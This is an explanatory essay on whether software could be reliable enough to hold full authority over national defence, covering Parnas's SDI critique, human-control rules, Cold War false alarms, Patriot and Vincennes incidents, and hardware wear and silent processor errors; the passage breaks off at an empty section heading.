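# Whether software could be reliable enough to hold complete authority over national defence

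## The argument and where it comes from

Complete authority over a nation's defence is the power to detect an attack, decide on a response and carry it out without human approval or veto. Software engineers have long asked whether software could ever be reliable enough to hold that power. They debated the question most fully in 1985, over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, after the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a government advisory panel on the plan and wrote down his reasons.

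The case against complete authority has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Hardware wears out, so some components will fail during the system's life.
2. Correcting bugs brings diminishing returns, so a large program keeps some of them however long its makers work on it.
3. Nobody can verify logic that rarely runs, and the logic that matters most here runs only in an attack.
4. The designers and the public therefore could not justifiably be confident that the system would work.

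Conclusion: no software system should hold complete authority over national defence.

Worn hardware and leftover bugs affect how often the system would fail, while unverifiable logic limits what anybody could know about its reliability before a war. People who discuss the argument often confuse the two. The list also leaves out two assumptions. Premise 4 follows only if confidence cannot come from another source, such as a mathematical proof or a simulation. The conclusion also needs a rule that nobody should hand over such dangerous power without justified confidence. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion because they think human commanders are worse.

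### Faults, failures and trust

A fault is a defect in a program or a component, and "bug" is the usual word for a fault in a program. A calendar program that treats every fourth year as a leap year has a bug, but it will do no harm until 2100. A failure happens when a system does not do what is required of it, as when a phone alarm stays silent on the morning of a flight. Many faults never cause a failure, so the number of bugs in a system is a poor guide to how it will behave.

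Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. A lift might have a 99 per cent chance of running for a month without stopping between floors, given ordinary office traffic. The figure no longer applies if everyone crowds in at once during a fire.

A program is correct when it matches its specification, the written statement of what it must do. A ticket machine that charges exactly the fare on its price list is correct, even if a clerk typed the wrong fare into the list. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, regard the popular view that software fails because bugs make it depart from its specification as incomplete. One reason it is incomplete is that software can also fail by following a specification that is wrong, as the ticket machine does.

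Trustworthiness is justified confidence that the probability of a catastrophic fault is acceptably low. The computer scientist Neumann describes a backup diesel generator that passed its periodic tests but stopped in a real power cut, because the pump that kept its tank full ran on mains electricity. Its owners had a good deal of evidence about the generator, but all of it came from tests run while the mains was on.

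### Reagan's speech and the plan for a shield

SDI began with a speech on 23 March 1983. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, President Reagan (1983) asked whether Americans might live securely behind a defence that destroyed Soviet missiles before they landed, without relying on the threat of instant retaliation. He called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He ordered only a long-term research programme, warned that the task might outlast the century, and said that the United States would keep its nuclear deterrent in the meantime.

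The Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984) gave an engineering outline a year later. It was the public summary of a study by more than fifty scientists and engineers under James Fletcher, who divided a missile's flight into four phases. In the boost phase, the engines burn and are easy to see. In the post-boost phase, a carrier vehicle releases warheads and decoys. These coast above the atmosphere in midcourse and fall back through it in the terminal phase. A single future booster might carry tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, so a defence that hit it early would have at least a hundred fewer objects to deal with later.

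The team considered attacks of up to 3,000 missiles and 30,000 warheads, or somewhat more. Against an attack of that size it recommended several layers of defence, because the leakage rates of imperfect layers multiply. If each of three layers lets 10 per cent through, the total leakage is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, so 30 of 30,000 warheads would still arrive. This calculation also holds only if the layers fail independently, and they would all be connected by battle management, the software that tracks targets, assigns weapons to them and judges the results. Fletcher's team granted that the computers of the 1960s could not have done this job, but thought that the necessary facilities would "in all likelihood" now be realised.

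### Parnas resigns

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office in charge of the programme, set up a panel on computing for battle management. In May 1985 it asked Parnas to join at $1,000 a day, as he recalled in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1988). He was an unlikely critic of the programme, since he held military clearances, consulted for the Navy and had helped develop the battle computer program of the A-7 fighter-bomber. Mohr reported in the New York Times (*Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, 1985) that Parnas reached his view after attending the panel's first meeting and thinking the problem over. He resigned on 28 June.

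Eight short essays accompanied the letter, and Parnas (1985) published them in full in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He wrote that he objected to this project, not to weapons in general. The essays discuss why software is unreliable, why the SDI software would be untrustworthy, and why neither ordinary methods nor foreseeable research would change that. Two dismiss artificial intelligence and mathematical proofs of programs as solutions, and the last argues against funding SDI merely for its by-products.

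James Offutt, the naval officer who received the letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable enough. But he said the panel's job was to find new ones, and he was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic testing. The panel's remaining members responded in December in the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization*, and the computer scientist John McCarthy discussed the affair in his *Statement on SDI* (1985).

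### Why software differs from a bridge

Parnas began by contrasting two kinds of engineering product. Continuous functions describe the first kind, such as a bridge or an analogue circuit, at least within its normal operating range, so a small change in the input always produces a correspondingly small change in the output. An engineer who tests a bridge with ten tonnes and then twenty therefore also learns something about how it will carry fifteen. The engineer can use mathematics to work out what happens between the tested loads, and needs testing mainly to confirm that the parts stay within their range.

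In software, a small change in input can cause a large change in output. For example, a counter that stores whole numbers in 16 binary digits, one of them for the sign, can count up to 32,767. On many machines, adding one more gives −32,768, so a change of one in the input changes the output by 65,535. A tester who got correct results at 32,000 and 32,500 would not know that the counter fails a few hundred values later.

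An engineer can get round this in a system with few possible states by testing them all, but large programs have too many. A program with just 100 independent yes-or-no variables has 2^100 combinations, about 10^30, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years. Computer chips also have enormous numbers of states, but Parnas pointed out that manufacturers assemble them from many copies of small circuits and can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Programs contain little repetition of that sort. He recommended dividing programs into modules and replacing continuous mathematics with logic, both of which help, but in his experience neither removed the surprises that come from many modules interacting.

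So premise 1 is not really his. He considered computer hardware comparatively reliable, and where he worried about losing it, he was thinking of enemy action rather than wear. Premise 2 is closer to his view. He wrote that companies release a program once they are finding new errors at a rate managers will accept, and that corrections often introduce new errors.

The contrast with bridges does not by itself prove that a particular program will fail. Parnas acknowledged this when he asked why so many programs are reliable enough to use. He answered that they become so through trial and error. Programmers expect to be wrong at first, so they test and correct their programs, and users report the remaining errors. He therefore had to show that SDI could not go through that process.

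### Six characteristics of the battle-management software

Parnas listed six characteristics of the proposed software and drew an inference from each. First, the software would have to track targets and tell them from decoys, when nobody could know beforehand how either would behave in flight. Programmers who write fire-control software have to make assumptions about the enemy's weapons, and these determine how often the program samples a sensor, how it filters out noise and how it recognises a target. An enemy who changes his weapons on the day of battle can make the assumptions false, and Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" as a result. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, describes a later case of the same weakness. Investigators who reviewed a contractor's programs for telling warheads from decoys found that the programs worked properly, provided the Pentagon was right about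 which warheads and decoys the enemy would use.

Parnas next argued that an attacker would be destroying the network's sensors, computers and the links between them, so nobody could say which parts would survive. Engineers can build programs that keep running when components fail, but Parnas had seen this succeed only under four conditions, none of which SDI met: past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

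Parnas also argued that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. He wrote that no large software system had ever gone into service without such tests. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software required extensive ground tests and then flight tests, and bugs still turned up in combat. He concluded that "no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system".

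He also argued that software becomes reliable only through corrections made in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. An attack might last thirty minutes, leaving people little chance to intervene and none to correct the program.

The software would also face hard deadlines. Programmers usually ensure that software meets such deadlines by scheduling in advance for the heaviest possible load. Here the load would depend on the attacker, and the computers left to handle it would depend on the damage. Nobody could state the worst case, so nobody could be confident that the system would meet its deadlines.

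The last characteristic was the number of separate programs in the system. Each type of sensor and weapon would need its own large program, and separate teams would go on changing those programs for years after deployment. The whole system would be much larger than any attempted before. Experience showed that difficulty grows with a system's size, the number of parts that people can modify independently and the number of interfaces between them.

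These points are not equally strong. Better methods or more money might overcome the difficulties of size and changing parts, and Bowyer notes that Parnas held his argument did not depend on size. Bowyer reduces the argument to three premises: the specification depends on an adversary, realistic testing is impossible, and there is no time for repair during an attack. He also compares SDI with chess programs, telephone exchanges, the space shuttle, nuclear power plants and fighter jets on six properties that make software hard to design and test, such as an adversary who wants to fool the system, and only SDI has all six. When an opponent brought up the shuttle in a 1985 debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Parnas replied that NASA can postpone a launch until the last second, whereas a president cannot ring Moscow to delay a war.

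Bowyer raises an objection that is awkward for Parnas. Most people who accept Parnas's case against a shield facing tens of thousands of warheads are less sure that it applies to a defence against a handful from a small state, yet an argument from principle should apply equally to both. Bowyer suggests that the difference is spare capacity, since designers can build in a wide margin against a small threat. That seems right for overload and lost components, but spare capacity helps much less when a program mistakes warheads for decoys.

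### "It would fail" and "nobody could know"

One claim against the system is that it has a high probability of failing on demand, that is, of not responding properly to a real attack. A different claim is that no evidence available before the attack could justify believing that this probability is low enough. The second claim can be true even of a system that would have worked perfectly. Similarly, a skydiver can refuse a parachute that a stranger packed in the dark without thinking that it will stay shut.

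Parnas claimed both that the system would fail and that no one could trust it. He made the first claim when he predicted fatal errors and when he wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted. The New York Times headline reported this claim. But his essay on the SDI software concludes that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded", and he told Mohr that the worst thing was that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". By the following year, this second claim had become his main argument. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) based it on the impossibility of verifying the software's correctness by actual use.

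Parnas had good reason to argue that the missile shield could not be trusted, rather than that it would fail. Reagan wanted to free the country from reliance on retaliation. A government that cannot trust its shield has to keep its missiles, which defeats the shield's purpose even if it would have worked. The claim is also easier to defend, because Parnas did not have to predict how an unwritten program would behave.

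At the MIT debate Charles Seitz, who had stayed on the panel, argued that a suitable architecture made the software feasible. Bowyer sums up the exchange as "We can't test it" against "We can build it", though he admits that this oversimplifies. He judges that Seitz left Parnas's argument standing. That is fair as to whether anyone could know the software would work, though Seitz did have a reply to anyone who claimed it was impossible to build. Parnas wanted the kind of confidence a driver has when turning the ignition key, which comes from the car having started yesterday.

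People kept mixing the two claims. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Congress's technical advisers thought a "catastrophic failure" was likely the first time anyone used the system. The advisers' own report, the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software*, also stressed the difficulty of testing the software realistically. Events never settled either claim. According to editorial commentary in an online edition of Reagan's address, the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without producing an operable system.

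### How far SDI was from complete authority

SDI was narrower in scope than complete authority over national defence. Its designers meant it to stop ballistic missiles, and the Department of Defense study left bombers, cruise missiles and conventional forces to others. The nuclear deterrent stayed under separate command. Jarrell (1989), writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy institute, listed giving human commanders the means to manage the whole system as one of the tasks of battle management. The speed of missiles would have left those commanders little time to act. Complete authority would instead remove their veto by design, and would do so for every kind of force.

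A missile shield that fires at nothing mostly wastes interceptors, but a system in command of all forces could start the war it was meant to prevent if it launched weapons when no attack was under way. Its owners would therefore need confidence both that it would respond to a real attack and that it would never respond to an imaginary one. Years of peacetime operation would give them some evidence about false launches but almost none about how the system would perform in an attack.

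Parnas's point about repair time applies fully only to a sudden nuclear attack, because a conventional war can last for months, long enough for programmers to find and fix bugs. His point about the adversary applies to any war, because an enemy who learns what the software expects has good reason to do something else.

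## What complete authority would require, and how human decision-makers perform

A computer used to detect incoming missiles has considerable influence over national defence, because the general who relies on it has little other information. It lacks complete authority because people can still decide whether to act on its output. How much they can do varies between systems, and sometimes from one hour to the next within the same system.

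### Advising, acting unless vetoed, acting alone

An advisory system recommends actions, but nothing happens until a person gives an order. A system subject to veto acts by itself unless a person watching it steps in. A system acts alone when nobody can stop it. Academics describe the human as "in the loop" in the first case and "on the loop" in the second. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

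Some weapon systems on warships and in air-defence batteries can already fire unless a person stops them. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, has automatic modes in which it fires at anything that meets conditions the crew entered beforehand, unless the crew orders it to hold. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence missile system, has a similar mode. This authority is narrow, because officers choose the mode and the conditions, and each system defends only one ship or area.

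How much authority software has depends on orders as well as engineering. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole attack by itself. An operator must still approve each strike, according to a 2023 interview with the head of Anduril, which makes the drone. A government could therefore move a long way towards giving software complete authority without writing any new code, by no longer requiring operators to approve strikes.

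A veto can also be nearly worthless if the person who holds it lacks the time to use it or has no information that did not come through the machine. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) reported that a Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Satellites would detect its engine within seconds and deliver processed data within minutes, and ground radars would pick it up about halfway through its flight. Missiles from submarines near the coast would take less time to arrive. Borning also noted that the armed forces were starting to merge data from many sensors by computer because people could no longer do it fast enough, and that this left less time to check the result.

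### Colossus and Perimeter

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) depicts a complete handover. The American president announces that, since that morning, the defence of the nation and the free world "has been the responsibility of a machine". According to Kirkus Reviews, which quoted the speech, nobody can touch the machine once it has started, let alone turn it off. The machine, Colossus, then finds a Soviet counterpart called Guardian, and the two begin to make threats.

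This fits the definition of complete authority, even though the president approved the handover. The relevant approval must be for each use of force, since otherwise any machine that a person once switched on would count as under human control.

Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is the closest real case. The Soviet Union tested it in 1984 and put it on duty in 1985, so that it could retaliate after an attack that had killed its leadership. Most of what outsiders know comes from retired Soviet officers, above all Valery Yarynich, and from the American writers Bruce Blair and David Hoffman. By their account, the high command had to switch Perimeter on in a crisis. The system monitored for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, the decision passed to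 a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the missiles below.

Hoffman reports that the Soviets considered a version of Perimeter without officers but rejected it. If that is right, Perimeter never had complete authority, because people had to approve the launch. But the officers in the bunker would have had little information beyond what the system gave them. The head of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter still existed. Russia has not published how it works today, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officers are still there.

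### Rules on human control

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", although the requirement sounds like a ban on complete authority. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that nobody had stated what level is appropriate or who decides. American diplomats had defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the setting. The directive also excludes cyber weapons (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon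 systems*, 2023), though a system in charge of a whole country's defence would presumably have some.

The bigger obstacle seems to be a less famous clause, which requires a weapon to have demonstrated its reliability "under realistic conditions". Parnas objected to SDI because nobody could arrange such conditions short of a war, so a system with complete authority would fail this clause however "appropriate" is interpreted.

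Nuclear weapons have had separate rules. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use them. Congress included a milder statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which said that artificial intelligence (AI) should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out such a decision. Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024. They did not define control, and neither country gained a way to check the other's compliance.

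President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. He also rescinded a Biden memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human from critical steps in a president's nuclear decision, so the prohibition appears to have lapsed. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex.

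The same memorandum does require military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action, so a system that nobody can veto would not qualify. Military doctrine, however, is moving toward less human control. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guide to choosing targets. The guide now foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

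Congress may settle by law whether software can launch nuclear weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would bar AI and autonomous systems from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would also require other autonomous weapons to allow human intervention and manual control, and require the Pentagon's testing office to test them against "adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon had just asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, though a separate Senate bill proposed to do so. The House committee's version is vaguer and defers more to the Pentagon. Negotiators were still working on a final text in November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

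### One threshold, two kinds of error

Patriot air defence batteries have made two opposite kinds of error, false launches and failures on demand. They shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and in 1991 a battery at Dhahran never fired at an incoming Iraqi missile.

A warning system has to fire at some level of evidence. Raising that level makes false alarms rarer but missed attacks more common, so designers cannot reduce both errors just by adjusting it. Suppose a computer combines all its sensor readings into one score a day. On days without an attack, the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. During attacks, they follow the same curve centred on 5. The system launches whenever the score exceeds a threshold.

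| Threshold | Quiet days with a false launch | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 16% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 50% |

Better sensors can improve both columns by moving the curves apart. If attacks scored around 8 instead of 5, a threshold of 5 would miss about 0.1 per cent of them.

Because attacks are rare, false launches are a bigger problem than they appear in the table. If an attack came on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years, more than 99% of alarms at a threshold of 3 would be false, even though the system would catch nearly every attack. An officer who doubts an alarm in peacetime is therefore usually right.

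Real systems also perform worse than a bell curve predicts, because their largest errors tend to come from things nobody put in the model. On 5 October 1960, according to Borning, the American warning centre's computers falsely reported a massive missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, so raising the threshold from 99 to 99.5 per cent would not have helped. A radar at Thule in Greenland had picked up the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should behave.

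### How rare a false launch would have to be

In a shorter chapter with the same title as his article, Borning wrote that military computers whose failure could start a nuclear war need a higher standard of reliability than any others, because the possible disaster is so great, but he didn't give a number. If, for example, a country accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false launch over fifty years, the limit would be 2 in 100,000 a year, or one false launch in 50,000 years. A year has about 8,766 hours, so this is about 2.3 false launches per billion hours.

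Civil aviation has a similar figure. American and European regulators want any failure condition that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. They derived this limit from past accident rates. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk from aircraft systems equally among them.

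The defence target covers every way in which the system could launch falsely, while the aviation figure covers only one failure condition, so the two can't be compared directly even though the defence target is 2.3 times higher. If there were also a hundred ways to launch falsely, and the target were divided equally among them, each would be allowed only 0.023 false launches per billion hours. That is more than forty times stricter than the rule for airliners.

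The target is reasonable given the stakes. If a false launch led to a war that killed 100 million people, a yearly chance of 2 in 100,000 would mean an average of 2,000 deaths a year. Many people would want a lower limit. Accepting a 1 in 100 chance over the fifty years would raise the limit to 23 false launches per billion hours, which is still very low.

The calculation assumes that the risk is constant over time, but it would probably be concentrated in crises. Under a policy of launch-on-warning, a country fires back on sensor evidence before any enemy warhead has exploded. Borning expected that a country which adopted this policy would switch it on only during a crisis. The country would in effect be admitting that its warning system was not fully reliable, then relying on it when caution mattered most. Years of operation in calm periods would therefore be weak evidence even about the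 risk of false launches.

### Alarms that people stopped

A fair objection is that people make mistakes too. Nobody has shown that presidents and generals would keep false launches down to one in 50,000 years, so it is reasonable to ask why a machine should have to.

The false alarms of the Cold War are the best evidence that people add something to warning decisions. According to later accounts, officers doubted the Thule alarm partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. No radar could have supplied that fact, and the designers of a warning program would probably not have included it.

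On 9 November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape of a simulated attack into a computer at NORAD, the North American air-defence command. The computer was connected to the live warning system by human error. The alert lasted six minutes. Ten fighters took off from bases in the northern United States and Canada, and senior duty officers conferred to assess the threat. People caused the false alarm and also ended it. NORAD's procedures called for confirmation from an independent system, such as the radars that track missiles in flight, and the tape could not affect those radars.

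On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet bunker that received data from the early-warning satellites when the computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust the new system, but he admitted that he had not been sure. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Others would still have had to decide whether to launch, but Petrov kept a false report from reaching them as a real one.

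Borning thought the United States had been nowhere near launching during the false alert of 1979 or the two in June 1980, which began with a failed chip. He credited human judgment, procedures that left enough time for it, and the independent check. He was less confident about a crisis, because he expected officers to be slower to blame the computer.

One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a single massive nuclear attack. In fact, the jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled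 exercise. All four reports were wrong or misleading, so independent sources can offer less protection than they seem to.

### People who erred, or who trusted the machine

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off. It was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people aboard died. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but men in the control room had reported that it was descending towards them. The inquiry attributed this to stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning the crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw as one.

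This is the strongest case for automation, because Aegis's data were correct and the crew got them wrong. It still does not show that Aegis would not have fired without human control. The system measured height and speed well, but a program would also have needed rules for judging what the aircraft was and what its pilot intended. The people writing those rules would have made their own assumptions about airliners and fighters over a sea battle, perhaps no better than the crew's.

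In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, the computers made the first error and the people overseeing them did not catch it. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing its two crew. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found the classification criteria too broad, and criticised training that had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that the computer had shown an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and that the system fired because officers ordered the launchers made ready without realising it was in automatic firing mode.

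The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war, Iraq fired few missiles and many coalition aircraft were in the air. The operators could veto the software's decisions, but they had hardly any reason, time or training to do so.

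### What a handful of cases can show

These incidents can support different conclusions depending on which ones are selected. The cases of Petrov and the Thule officers support keeping people in charge, the Vincennes case is evidence against it, and the Patriot shootings suggest that a human supervisor may contribute less than the formal role implies.

Counting past successes does not help much either. Officers stopped all five alarms in 1960, 1979, 1980 (twice) and 1983, but officers who let 45 per cent of such alarms through would still have a one in twenty chance of stopping five in a row. The 66 years without a mistaken launch since the Thule alarm are equally weak evidence. If the risk of such a launch were 4.4 per cent a year, about two thousand times the target, there would still be a one in twenty chance of 66 years without one.

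The sample is also biased. If a false alarm had led to a nuclear war, there might have been no one left to record it. The public hears about it when people shoot down an airliner, but a crew that correctly ignores a computer may not even file a report. Governments also keep some incidents secret. Borning wrote in 1987 that he could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had produced false alarms. Petrov's false alarm had happened less than four years earlier, but the public did not learn of it until the 1990s.

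So the record does not show that people meet the target of one false launch in 50,000 years, and the warning systems alone fell far short of it. The United States had at least four serious false alarms between 1960 and 1980, or about one every five years. At that rate, meeting the target requires the checks between alarm and launch to stop all but one false alarm in 10,000. A machine with complete authority would have to perform those checks itself.

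In these cases, officers judged warnings to be false by using facts from outside the warning program, such as Khrushchev's whereabouts or the unlikelihood of an attack with only five missiles, and by checking sensors that did not share the program's mistake. Engineers could and should build in more independent sensors. Outside facts are harder to build in, because a programmer would have to know in advance which ones will matter. This is a reason to keep a human decision-maker, but a much weaker one if that person has neither time nor separate information, as with the Patriot crews.

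### The deterrence reply

Defenders of SDI argued that it could deter an attack without near-perfect software. McCarthy wrote in his draft *Computing for SDI* (1985) that "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." The Eastport Study Group made the same argument. It expected the first deployments to stop enough warheads to make an attacker less certain of the outcome, though not to give a near-perfect defence. By 2000 to 2010, it thought, a defence could be good enough that no Soviet planner could be reasonably sure of success.

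The logic is sound within limits. If an attacker will strike only when he is at least 95 per cent sure of success, and a working defence would spoil the attack, then a defence with slightly more than a 5 per cent chance of working is enough to deter him. Even a system that would fail nine times in ten when needed could do so. For deterrence, it hardly matters that the owner cannot verify the software, as long as the attacker cannot verify that it is broken.

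That last condition is a weak spot, because an attacker may learn about a flaw by spying, or create one by building decoys that the program does not recognise, and could then reach his 95 per cent. The reply also still relies on retaliation, which Reagan hoped to do without. But it is a good answer to "the shield might not work", and Parnas's argument about trust does not refute it.

Deterrence does not prevent false launches. It works by discouraging an enemy who is considering an attack, and there is no such enemy when a machine mistakes the moon for a missile. A system with only a 10 per cent chance of working in a real attack might still deter one, but no gain in deterrence would offset a 10 per cent chance of launching when there is no attack.

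The two aims can conflict, because lowering the launch threshold to make retaliation more certain would also make false launches more frequent. Borning treats the American and Soviet forces as one interacting system, in which an alert on one side can set off an alert on the other, and the two become more tightly coupled in a crisis. If each side had handed its forces to a machine, a false alarm in one machine could lead it to launch a real attack, which the other would then detect.

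The Eastport Study Group did not extend its argument to complete authority. It wrote that human intervention was necessary to control strategic forces, and that a purely defensive system might need less. It added that early warning from SDI's sensors need not trigger an automatic response and could give people more time to decide.

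## Hardware wear and the limits of duplication

Every computer eventually breaks, and a defence network with thousands of processors would nearly always contain a few broken ones. Engineers usually deal with this by duplication, running several computers side by side so that the working ones can outvote one that goes wrong. Duplication works well when the computers fail independently, but it helps much less when they share a weakness, and computers that run the same program share all its bugs.

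### How chips wear out

Electric current slowly damages a chip, even though the chip has no moving parts. In electromigration, electrons flowing through a thin metal wire push its atoms along until a gap opens in the wire or the displaced metal touches a neighbouring wire. Engineers use Black's equation to estimate how long a wire will last. In this equation, the wire's life typically falls with the square of the current density, so doubling the current through the same wire cuts its life to about a quarter. Heat also shortens the wire's life, and in a chip that already runs hot, another ten degrees can nearly halve it.

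Transistors age as well. Electric charge builds up in the insulating layer between a transistor's control terminal and the channel it switches, so the transistor needs a higher voltage and switches more slowly. A slow circuit may not finish its work before the processor's next clock tick. The processor then uses a wrong value, perhaps only when it is hot or when certain numbers pass through that circuit. The insulating layer can also break down as tiny defects accumulate until they form a conducting path through it.

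Radiation can corrupt data without harming the chip. A neutron from cosmic rays, or an alpha particle from impurities in the packaging, leaves a trail of charge that can flip a stored 1 to a 0. Rewriting the correct value fixes the error. Memory makers guard against such flips by adding eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any single flip and detect any two. Check bits protect stored data, but they do not check the processor's arithmetic.

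The failure rate of hardware usually follows a "bathtub curve" as it ages. The rate starts high because parts with manufacturing defects fail early, stays low for years, then rises as parts wear out. Manufacturers can prevent many early failures by running new parts hot before selling them, and owners can avoid late failures by replacing old parts in time, though this would be harder on a satellite. Armed forces are often slow to replace old parts. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) listed a 20-year-old processor that NORAD still used as an alternative route for messages.

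### Processors that give wrong answers silently

A computer that stops working is fairly easy to deal with because its owner notices, but in 2021 engineers at Google and Meta described processors that gave wrong answers without any error signal. Google's *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reported a few faulty cores (processing units on a chip) for every several thousand machines. One core encrypted data wrongly but made the matching mistake when decrypting them, so the data looked fine until another machine tried to read them. Repeating the calculation on the same core would not have exposed the fault.

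*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes tests on hundreds of thousands of Meta's machines that found hundreds of faulty processors. In one case, a core calculated 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156. A program that used the calculation to work out file sizes treated some files as empty and skipped them. Tracing an error like that can take engineers months.

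In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), Wang and colleagues studied more than a million processors at Alibaba and found that about 3.6 in 10,000 were faulty in this way. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts Meta's rate higher, at about one machine in 1,000. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a machine can hold more than one processor and the companies used different tests. At these rates, a defence network of 10,000 processors would contain about four to ten that sometimes compute wrongly. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), counted 84 computers in the American warning system. Even a network that small would have a 3 to 8 per cent chance of containing at least one faulty processor.

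*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), written partly by Google engineers, reports that faulty processors produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. Defective machine learning chips had a slightly higher rate. Radiation causes errors far less often. The "test escapes" in the title are defective chips that pass factory tests, and there are at least ten times as many of them as manufacturers aim for. Since the same chips err repeatedly, an owner who keeps testing can find and remove them. Researchers are still working on ways to catch errors as they happen, and *ITHICA* (2026) proposes checking instructions within a running program.

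*SiliFuzz* (2021) describes a way of finding bad processors by running the same test programs on many machines and comparing the results. It distinguishes electrical defects, which affect individual chips, from logic bugs, which affect every chip of the same design. Comparing two chips of the same model can expose an electrical defect, but both will give the same wrong answer if the design has a logic bug. In 1994, for example, Intel's Pentium chips got certain divisions slightly wrong because a table built into the design was missing some entries, and three of those chips would have given the same wrong result.

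### Voting, and failures with a shared cause

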